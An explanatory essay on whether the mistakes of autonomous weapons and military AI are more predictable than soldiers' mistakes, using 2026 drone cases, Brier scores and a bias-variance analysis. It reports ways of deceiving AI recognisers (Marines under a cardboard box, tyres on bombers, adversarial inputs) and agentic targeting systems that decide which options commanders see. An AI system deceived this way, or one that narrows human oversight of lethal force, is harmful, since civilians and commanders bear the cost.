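# Are the mistakes of military AI more predictable than human mistakes?

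## Autonomous weapons and what counts as a mistake

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Some supporters of these weapons argue that machines err in more regular ways than soldiers do, so engineers can foresee the mistakes, find them in testing and fix them. Critics answer that complex systems show emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the parts and is hard to foresee from the parts themselves, so the worst mistakes may appear only in use.

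Both positions draw on ordinary experience with automation. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares autopilots with alarm clocks. Autopilots have made flying safer, but an alarm clock mistakenly set to "p.m." instead of "a.m." will work exactly as designed and let its owner oversleep. Scharre expected autonomous weapons to share both traits. They might well outperform people under normal conditions, but fail badly in situations their programmers had not planned for.

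### Who chooses the target

Definitions of autonomy in weapons mostly depend on who selects the target. Public debate has largely adopted the definitions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs how the armed forces develop and use such weapons.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects each target, and the machine may search for candidates, track them, time the shot and home in on the target. The person may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but permission to attack any tank of a given model would be too broad. Specialists call this arrangement a "human in the loop". One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air for a target, then dive on it and explode). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an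 Overhaul* (2026), operators of the earlier versions flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive, although the guidance system could keep pursuing a chosen target after the radio link failed.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person, called a "human on the loop", watches and can stop it. The directive provides for using such weapons, for example, to defend ships and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve every shot. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, but seems to have run them more cautiously in practice. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which would make the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon.

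The remaining possibility is a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control. (The American term "autonomous weapon" covers supervised and unsupervised weapons alike.)

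The kind of human control determines how long a mistake can continue. Scharre measured a system's "damage potential" by the harm it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before every attack, so the operator has a chance to catch an error at the next request. A supervised weapon can keep attacking while signals travel and the operator notices the problem and works out a response. An unsupervised weapon can continue until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition, so a vehicle with a full magazine can make many wrong attacks, while a drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one.

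The same weapon can move between these categories. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya without a data link to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous there. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this, saying that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Just Security points out that whether the drone operates autonomously depends as much on military policy as on engineering. A good record from when a person approved each attack is therefore weak evidence of how the same weapon would perform without that approval.

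### What the software does

Weapons under the same kind of control can run on very different software, and the software greatly affects which mistakes to expect.

In the oldest approach, engineers write fixed rules for when to attack, and the machine applies them. This works well against radars, because they emit a signal that engineers can specify in advance. But the machine follows its rules exactly even when they don't fit the situation, a weakness Scharre calls brittleness.

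A tank under a camouflage net is much harder to describe in rules, so developers use trained recognisers for such targets. They typically show a program many images with the objects labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers don't write the resulting criterion and usually can't work it out from the numbers. Most recognisers stop changing once training ends, but some keep learning from new data in the field. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that a certificate for such a weapon may lose its meaning as the weapon changes.

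Drones can also cooperate, sharing data and dividing up a search or an attack. Anduril says its Lattice software links Altius drones into teams that one operator commands. Just Security gives an example of how a group can drift from its orders. A brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and the Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

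Agentic systems, the newest kind, pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources, tools and actions along the way. So far, militaries have used them mostly to advise commanders by reading incoming intelligence and proposing courses of action. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for a more ambitious version, in which AI systems also plan and carry out series of actions. Agentic systems don't fit neatly into the American categories because the directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons.

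### Mistakes, breakdowns and crimes

The mistake that matters most is what the Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The definition also covers excessive collateral damage, so an attack on the right target can qualify if it kills many more bystanders than the law, the unit's rules and the commander's intent allow. A mistake is therefore an outcome that the people who used the system did not intend, and the central case is an attack on the wrong target.

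A mechanical breakdown is different from a mistake. The directive uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, whatever the cause, and the causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error. A drone whose fuse does not work has failed, but it has attacked nobody. A breakdown can cause a mistake, as when a weapon with a damaged wing hits the wrong building. The dispute about predictability mostly concerns a less familiar possibility, in which every part works and the system still attacks the wrong thing.

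Deliberate crimes also fall outside the definition. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on purpose has hit the intended target. Scharre acknowledges that people commit atrocities in war as well as errors. Those atrocities may matter in an overall comparison of soldiers and machines, but not in a comparison of mistakes. People can commit such crimes with autonomous weapons too. If they send a weapon against civilians and it finds them, it has worked as they intended.

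An accurate attack ordered on bad grounds is harder to classify. Suppose an analyst takes a school for a barracks, a commander orders a strike, and the missile hits the building. The mistake was the analyst's, because the missile hit its assigned target. The result alone will often not reveal which kind of error occurred. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children when it hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. The damage could look the same whether a weapon aimed at the base went astray or a weapon accurately hit a wrongly chosen point.

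This distinction matters more when software gives the advice. If an AI system had misidentified the school as a barracks, the commander would still, in one sense, have intended to hit that building, and a strict reader of the Pentagon's definition might find no unintended engagement. A fair comparison has to attribute the error to the person or system that made the identification, because otherwise the errors of advisory systems will be counted as the commander's.

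Finally, wrong attacks and missed targets are different mistakes. A recogniser typically gives each object a score, and its designers choose the score above which the weapon attacks. Raising that threshold generally means fewer wrong attacks but lets more enemy vehicles through. A weapon that never fired would make no wrong attacks, but it would not meet the Department of Defense's definition of minimising failures, which is reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. A claim that a machine "makes fewer mistakes" than a soldier is therefore incomplete unless it includes the rates of both wrong attacks and missed targets.

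### The cases of 2026

Until recently, the debate about autonomous weapons was mostly about weapons that might exist one day. Three reports from the summer of 2026 changed that, though they establish less about mistakes than the headlines suggested.

In June, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human in the loop about two years earlier. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which relays the story, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters in a one-off test. They flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer who had not overseen the test in person. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones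 later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the Ukrainians inferred from this what the autonomous drones had done.

People chose the place, time and mode, and the software chose whom and what to attack inside that area. According to Kokhanovskyy, the users expected everything the drones found there to die, so probably only a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier would have counted as a wrong target. Without video, nobody could have counted such errors. Ukraine officially bars AI from making the final decision to attack. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) reports that officials and industry representatives justified leaving this decision to human operators by saying it lowers the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths.

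The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence that no one was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts reported that one module's unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

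The missing antenna would prove little by itself, because a drone without one might be following a programmed route. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point. The case for autonomy therefore rests mainly on the code, and that evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The Times reporters examined two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, judged that, if the findings hold, the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians.

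Here people chose the petrol station and the drone chose the object within it, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and blew up nearby, missing its target. On the published evidence, the cause was a steering fault, and there is no evidence that the recognition system mistook one object for another. Whether the three deaths were a mistake depends on what the operators intended when they sent an explosive drone to a place where civilians buy fuel. Local officials told the Times that petrol stations were among the targets.

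The third case involves no weapon. On 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for American commanders. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". It also says that the network does not select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision.

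Even on that description, the software determines which reports deserve attention, how they fit together and which options reach the commander's screen. The commander can hardly choose an option that the agents have left out. A wrong identification at this stage would lead to an accurate attack made on bad grounds. Oversight may also become harder as agents multiply. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme, who called it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent in the department performs and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

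American policy is moving towards more autonomy. On the day of the Agent Network announcement, Bloomberg disclosed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as NDTV reports. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,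 2026) reports that the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

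## What it means for a mistake to be predictable

The Ukrainians who launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut could predict where and roughly when the drones would attack, but not whom they would hit or how often the software would pick a wrong target. Whether such drones count as "predictable" depends on which of these the speaker means. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described the term as central to the debate on autonomous weapons but still ambiguous. The study it announced, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), recommended a common vocabulary and standard measures, according to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*.

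A system's mistakes are predictable to the extent that a specified person, with specified information, can say in advance how often the system will err, in which cases, in what form, and with how much harm. Someone may be able to predict one of these well and the others not at all.

### How often, when, in what form and how badly

A test can measure an image recogniser's overall error rate. If the recogniser mislabels 40 of 1,000 images, a commander can expect errors in about 4% of similar cases and plan for them, much as an insurer plans for fires. But the commander can't tell from the rate when a particular error is about to happen.

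To predict a system's mistakes, someone has to know in which cases it errs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. The results of two more depend on both in a fairly simple way, and those of the last two follow a complicated pattern, if any. A passenger planning a trip through foggy mountains can check the weather and decide against the fog-sensitive car. If a car has no simple pattern of failure, the passenger can rely on little besides the average.

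A system that fails in known conditions can be safer than one that performs better on average but fails unpredictably. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare a car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night with a car that does better overall but fails at random. They judge the first car safer because its driver knows when to take over. Nobody can take over an unsupervised weapon after launch, so its users can apply this knowledge only beforehand, when deciding where and when to launch it.

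The form of an error matters because people prepare for the errors they can imagine. A planner who expects a recogniser to confuse lorries with tanks can keep it away from roads that lorries use. Scharre describes a study of image recognisers that generally identified objects about as well as people do, but labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Few planners would have expected that error. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that machines make mistakes "that a human never would" because they lack any understanding of meaning or context.

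The same misidentification can also do very different amounts of damage depending on the weapon. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to governments discussing these weapons at the UN, Wallach (2016) uses a common definition of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. By that measure, an autonomous system that can launch a ballistic missile is far riskier than one with a machine gun, even if both misidentify targets equally often.

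Multiplying in this way gives an average, which doesn't show whether errors tend to happen together. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones a day and each has a 4% chance of attacking a wrong target, so there are four wrong attacks on an average day. If the drones err independently, the army will rarely see more than ten in one day. If they instead share a flaw that some condition triggers on 4% of days, every drone will attack a wrong target on those days and none will on the rest.

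Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a flaw. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Because a software flaw in one weapon is probably in all the others of its type, Scharre wants militaries to add up the possible damage from all the weapons of that type operating at the same time.

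### Forty errors in a thousand

A machine and a person can have the same error rate but quite different patterns of error. In a hypothetical test, a machine and a soldier each try to identify 1,000 objects, 100 in dust and 900 in clear air, and each makes 40 mistakes. The machine makes 36 of its mistakes in the dust, while the soldier errs 4% of the time in both conditions.

Is the machine more predictable? One way to find out is to ask forecasters for the probability of an error in each case, and then to score their answers. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable score in 1950, and Pacchiardi and colleagues apply it to forecasts about AI systems. It takes the gap between forecast and outcome in each case, squares it and averages the results:

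Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the forecast probability of an error in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the error happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

A forecaster who knows about the dust will predict a 36% chance of error for the machine in each dusty case and about 0.4% in each clear one. In the dust, the 36 errors add (0.36 − 1)² each and the 64 correct identifications add (0.36 − 0)² each, for a total of about 23. The 900 clear cases add about 4. Dividing the sum of 27 by 1,000 gives a score of 0.027. For the soldier, the best forecast is 4% every time, which gives a score of 0.038. A forecaster who doesn't know about the dust can do no better than predict 4% for the machine too, and so scores 0.038 for both the machine and the soldier.

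| | Errors in dust | Errors in clear air | Brier score, knowing about dust | Brier score, not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 36 of 100 | 4 of 900 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Soldier | 4 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

So the machine's mistakes are more predictable than the soldier's, but only for someone who knows about the dust. A commander who knows about it can use the machine in clear air and the soldier in dust, and expect 4 + 4 = 8 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 40.

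The same regularity is dangerous to someone who doesn't know about the dust. Suppose the army moves to a region where half the cases are dusty. The machine's error rate rises to about 18%, the average of its 36% rate in dusty cases and 0.4% rate in the others, while the soldier's stays at 4%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and use. A forecaster who knew about the dust could have calculated the new rate in advance, but a commander who had seen only the overall test result would expect less than a quarter of the errors that occur.

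Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the Brier score depends on how common errors are, which makes it awkward for comparing different systems directly. In the half-dusty region, the informed forecaster would score about 0.117 on the machine, much worse than before, even though they know just as much about dust. One remedy is to compare each forecaster with somebody who knows only the average error rate. On the original 1,000 cases, knowing about dust lowers the score by about 30% for the machine but doesn't lower it for the soldier.

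The score is also a poor measure of how well someone predicts rare events. If a weapon attacks a friendly unit once in 10,000 missions, a forecaster who always gives this a zero probability scores 0.0001, which looks almost perfect. Critics of autonomous weapons worry most about rare disasters like this, so a good average score would not reassure them.

### Constant and scattered errors

When people call machine mistakes regular, they often mean that a machine makes the same mistake again and again. Statisticians have a way to separate this kind of error from the scattered kind:

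error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and variance measures how far the individual answers spread around their own average. If t is the true value, x is one estimate, m is the average of many estimates, and E stands for the average over repeated attempts, then

E[(x − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(x − m)²]

Suppose a target is 1,000 metres away. A faulty rangefinder reads 1,030 metres every time, while a soldier guesses 970 half the time and 1,030 the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 900, or 30², because every reading and every guess is off by 30 metres. The rangefinder's error is all bias, since its readings never vary, and subtracting 30 metres corrects it, at least at that distance. The soldier's guesses are right on average, so their error is all variance, which no fixed correction can remove.

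*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applies the distinction between bias and variance to multiple-choice questions. Bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when a model errs in the same way every time, to 1, when all its errors are inconsistent. Error-incoherence rose as the language models in the study reasoned for longer.

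Bias corresponds to systematic error and variance to random error. Systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do, so it is easier to predict once someone has found it. If a rangefinder adds 30 metres to every reading, everyone who uses it will overestimate distances until someone checks it against a known distance.

The distinction between bias and random error also depends on what counts as "the same conditions". A typical recogniser that has stopped learning gives the same answer every time it receives the same photograph, so its error on that photograph is pure bias. But if it gets 36 of 100 dusty photographs wrong, the errors look random to a forecaster who knows only that the photographs are dusty. Closer study might show, for example, that most of the errors occur when the sun is low, which would make them more predictable even though the recogniser had not changed.

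### Who predicts, and with what information

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this dependence on the forecaster into its formal definition. A system's unpredictability is the best average score that forecasters with given methods and resources could achieve. In simplified form:

U(F) = the minimum, over all f in F, of E[S(f(x), y)]

F is the set of forecasting methods that someone can use in practice, and f is one of them. f turns the available information x into a forecast, and S scores that forecast against the outcome y, for example by the squared difference between them (the Brier score). A machine's unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the machine. In the dust example, it is 0.027 for people who know about the dust and 0.038 for people who don't.

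The developer of a weapon knows the software, the training data and the detailed test results, but may know little about the street where somebody will use it two years later. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, what the developer knows about it also goes out of date. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, contrasts such weapons with howitzers. A soldier who has learned to use one howitzer can use any other of the same model, but a soldier using a learning weapon would need to know both how the model works and what that particular machine has learned.

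Commanders know the ground, the weather and the enemy, but usually have only a summary of the software's behaviour. Even if they fully understood the software, they might not be able to predict what would happen when they used it. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a weapon works, from predictability in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome of using it. Anti-personnel landmines are predictable in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense. A mine explodes when something above a certain weight presses on it, but the people who lay it don't know who will step on it, or when.

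The ICRC applies the same reasoning to anti-radar weapons such as the Harpy. Such a weapon might always attack one type of radar signal and nothing else, but its user does not know which radar it will find, where it will attack or whether civilians will be nearby. An engineer could therefore be right to call the weapon predictable while a commander is right to call it unpredictable.

The broad sense sets a demanding standard, and supporters of autonomous weapons could object that soldiers do not meet it either, since an officer who sends out a patrol does not know whom it will encounter. The ICRC mainly compares autonomous weapons with weapons whose user chooses the target, time and place, and that comparison is fair. When autonomous weapons are compared with soldiers, uncertainty about whom they will encounter should count equally against both.

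Bystanders usually have the least information about when a system makes mistakes. A farmer may know better than any officer when lorries will raise dust on the road past the farm, but have no way of learning that a recogniser overhead makes most of its mistakes in dust. The developer's test results can protect the farmer only if they reach a commander who acts on them.

### Predictable to the enemy

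Enemies also try to predict a weapon's mistakes so that they can cause them. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for tricking a system by exploiting its predictable behaviour. An enemy can do this without breaking into the software if it knows, or guesses, which conditions cause the error.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* relays a story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad, and a squad of American Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected. The system detected none of the eight. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree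 in front of him.

The Marines had an unusual advantage, because they had spent six days watching what the system was learning as engineers collected data, and could infer that it had learned to recognize little besides walking people. An enemy would normally have to find the gap by trial and error. Scharre also cautioned that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023. But it does show how easily people can exploit a regular error, since the Marines needed only one day and a box to do so.

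Russia seems to have tried something similar in the war against Ukraine. Satellite photographs from August 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a bomber at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were there to confuse weapons that find targets by matching images. People looking at the photographs still recognised the bomber, but Moore, quoted by The Defense Post (2024), said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore's remarks do not establish that any missile missed because of the tyres.

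The box and the tyres were ways of making a machine miss its target, but deception can also make a machine find a target where there is none. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) discuss "adversarial attacks", which are inputs designed to make a trained system misclassify them. They argue that the debate about human control of weapons has lagged behind these techniques.

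In the dust example, an enemy who discovers the pattern will drive on dirt tracks whenever possible. The commander's forecast of 36% errors in dust remains correct, but the forecast of 4% overall does not, because the enemy now influences how many cases are dusty. If the commander responds by grounding the machine in dusty conditions, the enemy can keep it out of use by raising dust. The enemy can't exploit the soldier's errors this way, because they are equally common everywhere.

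Human soldiers also make regular mistakes that an enemy can exploit. Armies used camouflage and decoys, which depend on regularities in human perception, long before there was software to deceive. But a trick that works on one copy of a program will generally work on the others, and the enemy can keep using it until the developers change the software. The value of a regular error to a commander therefore depends partly on who discovers it first and how quickly the developers can fix it.

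### Accuracy, reliability and other neighbours

Predictability is different from accuracy, since a system that always gave the wrong answer would be perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compare systems by how many cases remain usable after a forecaster has rejected the ones likely to go wrong, rather than by predictability alone. In one of their illustrations, a system with 66% accuracy has a forecaster that scores 0.132, and a system with 50% accuracy has a forecaster that scores 0.029 (lower is better). The less accurate system is the better choice for users who can tolerate few errors, because they can pick out more cases in which to trust it.

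Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. A drone whose battery always dies below minus 20 degrees is unreliable in an Arctic winter, but anyone who knows about the battery can predict the failure. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also distinguishes reliability from predictability, noting that a failure can be predictable. Conversely, a landmine's mechanism may work every time, but nobody can foresee the consequences. Wallach thinks that engineers managed for a long time with measures of reliability alone, and needed a separate notion of predictability only when machines became more autonomous and began to learn.

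A deterministic system always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances, but it can still be hard to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says that a forecaster with unlimited computing power and complete information could in theory predict such a system perfectly, but that finding the perfect forecast would usually be impractical. The F-22s illustrate the practical difficulty. The same software failed in all eight aircraft at the date line, and the failure still took everyone by surprise. Random outcomes, meanwhile, can be predictable in aggregate. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, no forecaster can expect a better Brier score than 0.21 on single tosses, but anyone can predict about 700 heads in 1,000.

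Holland Michel treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements, so that AI should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand. People can understand why a landmine explodes without being able to predict the outcome. The reverse can be true of a trained recogniser, if tests have shown that it fails in dust but nobody can explain why.

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether it is enough for a weapon to do well in tests. A system might reach right answers in tests for wrong reasons, and the same logic might later produce disastrously wrong ones. An explanation of the system's logic would help most in conditions that the tests did not cover, where past results are a poor guide. Boothby adds that people can usually identify and understand a human decision-maker's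 error and learn from it, but with an AI process they may find out what went wrong too late, or never.

Lawyers have their own notion of foreseeability, which Scherer illustrates with an invented case. An autonomous weapon has learned in the Caucasus that houses with certain features often hide snipers. A lieutenant in Sana'a orders it to strike any sniper nests it detects, an order he has given other such weapons without incident. It fires a rocket-propelled grenade into a house and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor sniper position.

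Someone who knew both the street and what this particular machine had learned might have predicted the attack. But under the law of armed conflict, as Scherer explains it, a commander is responsible for a violation only if he knew or should have known that it would occur, based on information that put him on notice. Scherer doubts that any officer in the story had enough information to meet that standard. American tort law, which deals with compensation, has traditionally used the looser test of whether the defendant could have anticipated the injury.

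A commander who reads that a weapon misidentifies 4% of its targets can be nearly certain that it will attack some wrong targets in a long campaign, but that knowledge may not count as notice of any specific violation. Wallach emphasises that predictability comes in degrees, but a court must eventually decide whether the commander should have known.

### Where the safe region ends

The dust example assumes that somebody has already discovered that dust is the problem. In practice, the people who use a weapon may not know which conditions to avoid. Complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so Scharre considers it a common misunderstanding to call them simply unpredictable. But nobody can confidently verify their behaviour under all conditions. As systems become more complex, operators may become less certain about which conditions cause failures.

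*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the region inside that limit the "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system performs at least as well as its users require and forecasts of its performance stay within an acceptable margin of error. For the machine in the example, the envelope might be clear air. But 1,000 cases in clear air and dust provide no evidence about snow or smoke, or about a working tank parked beside a burnt-out one. Testers missed the F-22's limit even though it ran along the International Date Line, which most world maps show.

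More capable software can push the limit outwards and make it harder to locate. Scharre expects sophisticated systems to cope with more situations than simple ones, and also expects their operators to have more trouble predicting what they will do in any given situation. Wallach similarly warns that learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks while its behaviour as a whole becomes less predictable. (Groups of machines add a further complication, because a swarm can be hard to predict even when each drone in it is easy.)

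Wallach defines predictability as the expected behaviour occurring "within the task limits for which the system is designed". A weapon could satisfy this definition and still fail badly just outside those limits. The definition is therefore useful to a commander only if they can tell when the weapon is about to exceed its limits and can prevent that.

The ICRC would restrict a weapon's task, the area it covers and the time it operates, so that it is less likely to operate in conditions nobody has examined. In 2019 most autonomous weapons worked under such restrictions, mainly protecting ships, bases and territory from incoming missiles and other projectiles. The drones sent to Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia had to find their targets in much more varied surroundings.

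## The argument that machine mistakes are more predictable

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually argue that machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They less often argue that machines' mistakes will also be easier to foresee. That claim needs different evidence because, as the dust example showed, a machine and a soldier can have the same error rate without being equally predictable.

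### Fewer mistakes or more predictable ones

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. A robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it does not have to shoot before identifying its target. Fear and hysteria will not affect its judgement, and it can take in more information from its sensors without distorting it to fit its expectations. Arkin also expects robots to report their own side's violations more reliably than soldiers, who may protect one another. These are reasons to expect fewer wrong attacks and fewer crimes, but a commander can't use them to predict when or where the remaining errors will occur.

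Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes the same kind of claim. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported his view that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes in battle than humans and so reduce casualties. According to Breaking Defense (2019), he had earlier accused campaigners for a ban of accepting more civilian casualties to stop a weapon that might exist one day. He saw a greater danger in AI that analyses intelligence and recommends when to fire, especially when the weapons are nuclear.

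The US government has made a similar case at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US paper that the government was still citing in 2025, argued that automated targeting lets weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked on hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence that guidance helps a bomb hit a chosen point, but people had chosen the bridge, so it is no evidence of how well a machine chooses targets.

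A later American paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), comes closer to addressing predictability. It would allow commanders to rely on an autonomous function to the degree that it performs "accurately and consistently", and it treats a weapon that randomly attacked civilian objects as probably illegal. But the United States presented consistency as a condition for relying on a weapon, and did not claim that machines are more consistent than soldiers.

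In a paper for the American organisation CNA (2018), the CNA researcher Larry Lewis noted that human misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Lewis proposed that states compare the rates at which autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. Lewis was cautious about predictability, expecting that systems that change and adapt over time will "not be predictable in a deterministic sense" and that testers will need new methods for them.

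In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than soldiers "ever have or ever will". Heller's case does not require anyone to foresee what the machines do. It relies on another scholar's view that a machine remains an instrument of its developers and users even if nobody could have foreseen its specific behaviour.

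Scharre, who is better known for warning about the risks, gives the most explicit praise for machine predictability. He recommends teams of people and machines because they can combine the "predictability, reliability, and speed of automation" with human flexibility. Opponents of autonomous weapons also treat the claim as common. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* lists as a myth that they will be "reliable, predictable" and always comply with the commander's intent. It argues that the weapons' military advantage depends on unpredictable behaviour, but a weapon can surprise an enemy who knows little about it and still do what its owner expects.

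### Bogosian's calculator

After more than 100 experts asked the UN in 2017 to ban autonomous weapons, Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, defended the weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. He expected militaries to adopt machines for battlefield decisions only when they were good enough to replace humans, and thought they would then probably be at least as good as humans at avoiding errors. He also welcomed military use as a way to test AI, arguing that no machines would face stricter safety and reliability requirements than those built to kill.

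Bogosian addresses the worry that hackers might take over such weapons. A machine able to reason about military rules and its own duties, Bogosian argues, would probably be as sceptical of strange, apparently unlawful orders as a human soldier. Bogosian therefore cautions against imagining far-future weapons as a calculator with easily accessible buttons, or as "a computer with a predictable response to adversarial inputs".

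If a weapon is safe because it judges each strange input on its merits, rather than because it does the same simple thing every time, the case for predictable mistakes loses part of its support. The weapon's safety then depends on something like the judgement that critics want to leave to humans. Testers can still examine that judgement, much as an army examines its officers, by presenting many situations and counting the good answers. But they could not use the resulting score to predict which new trick will succeed.

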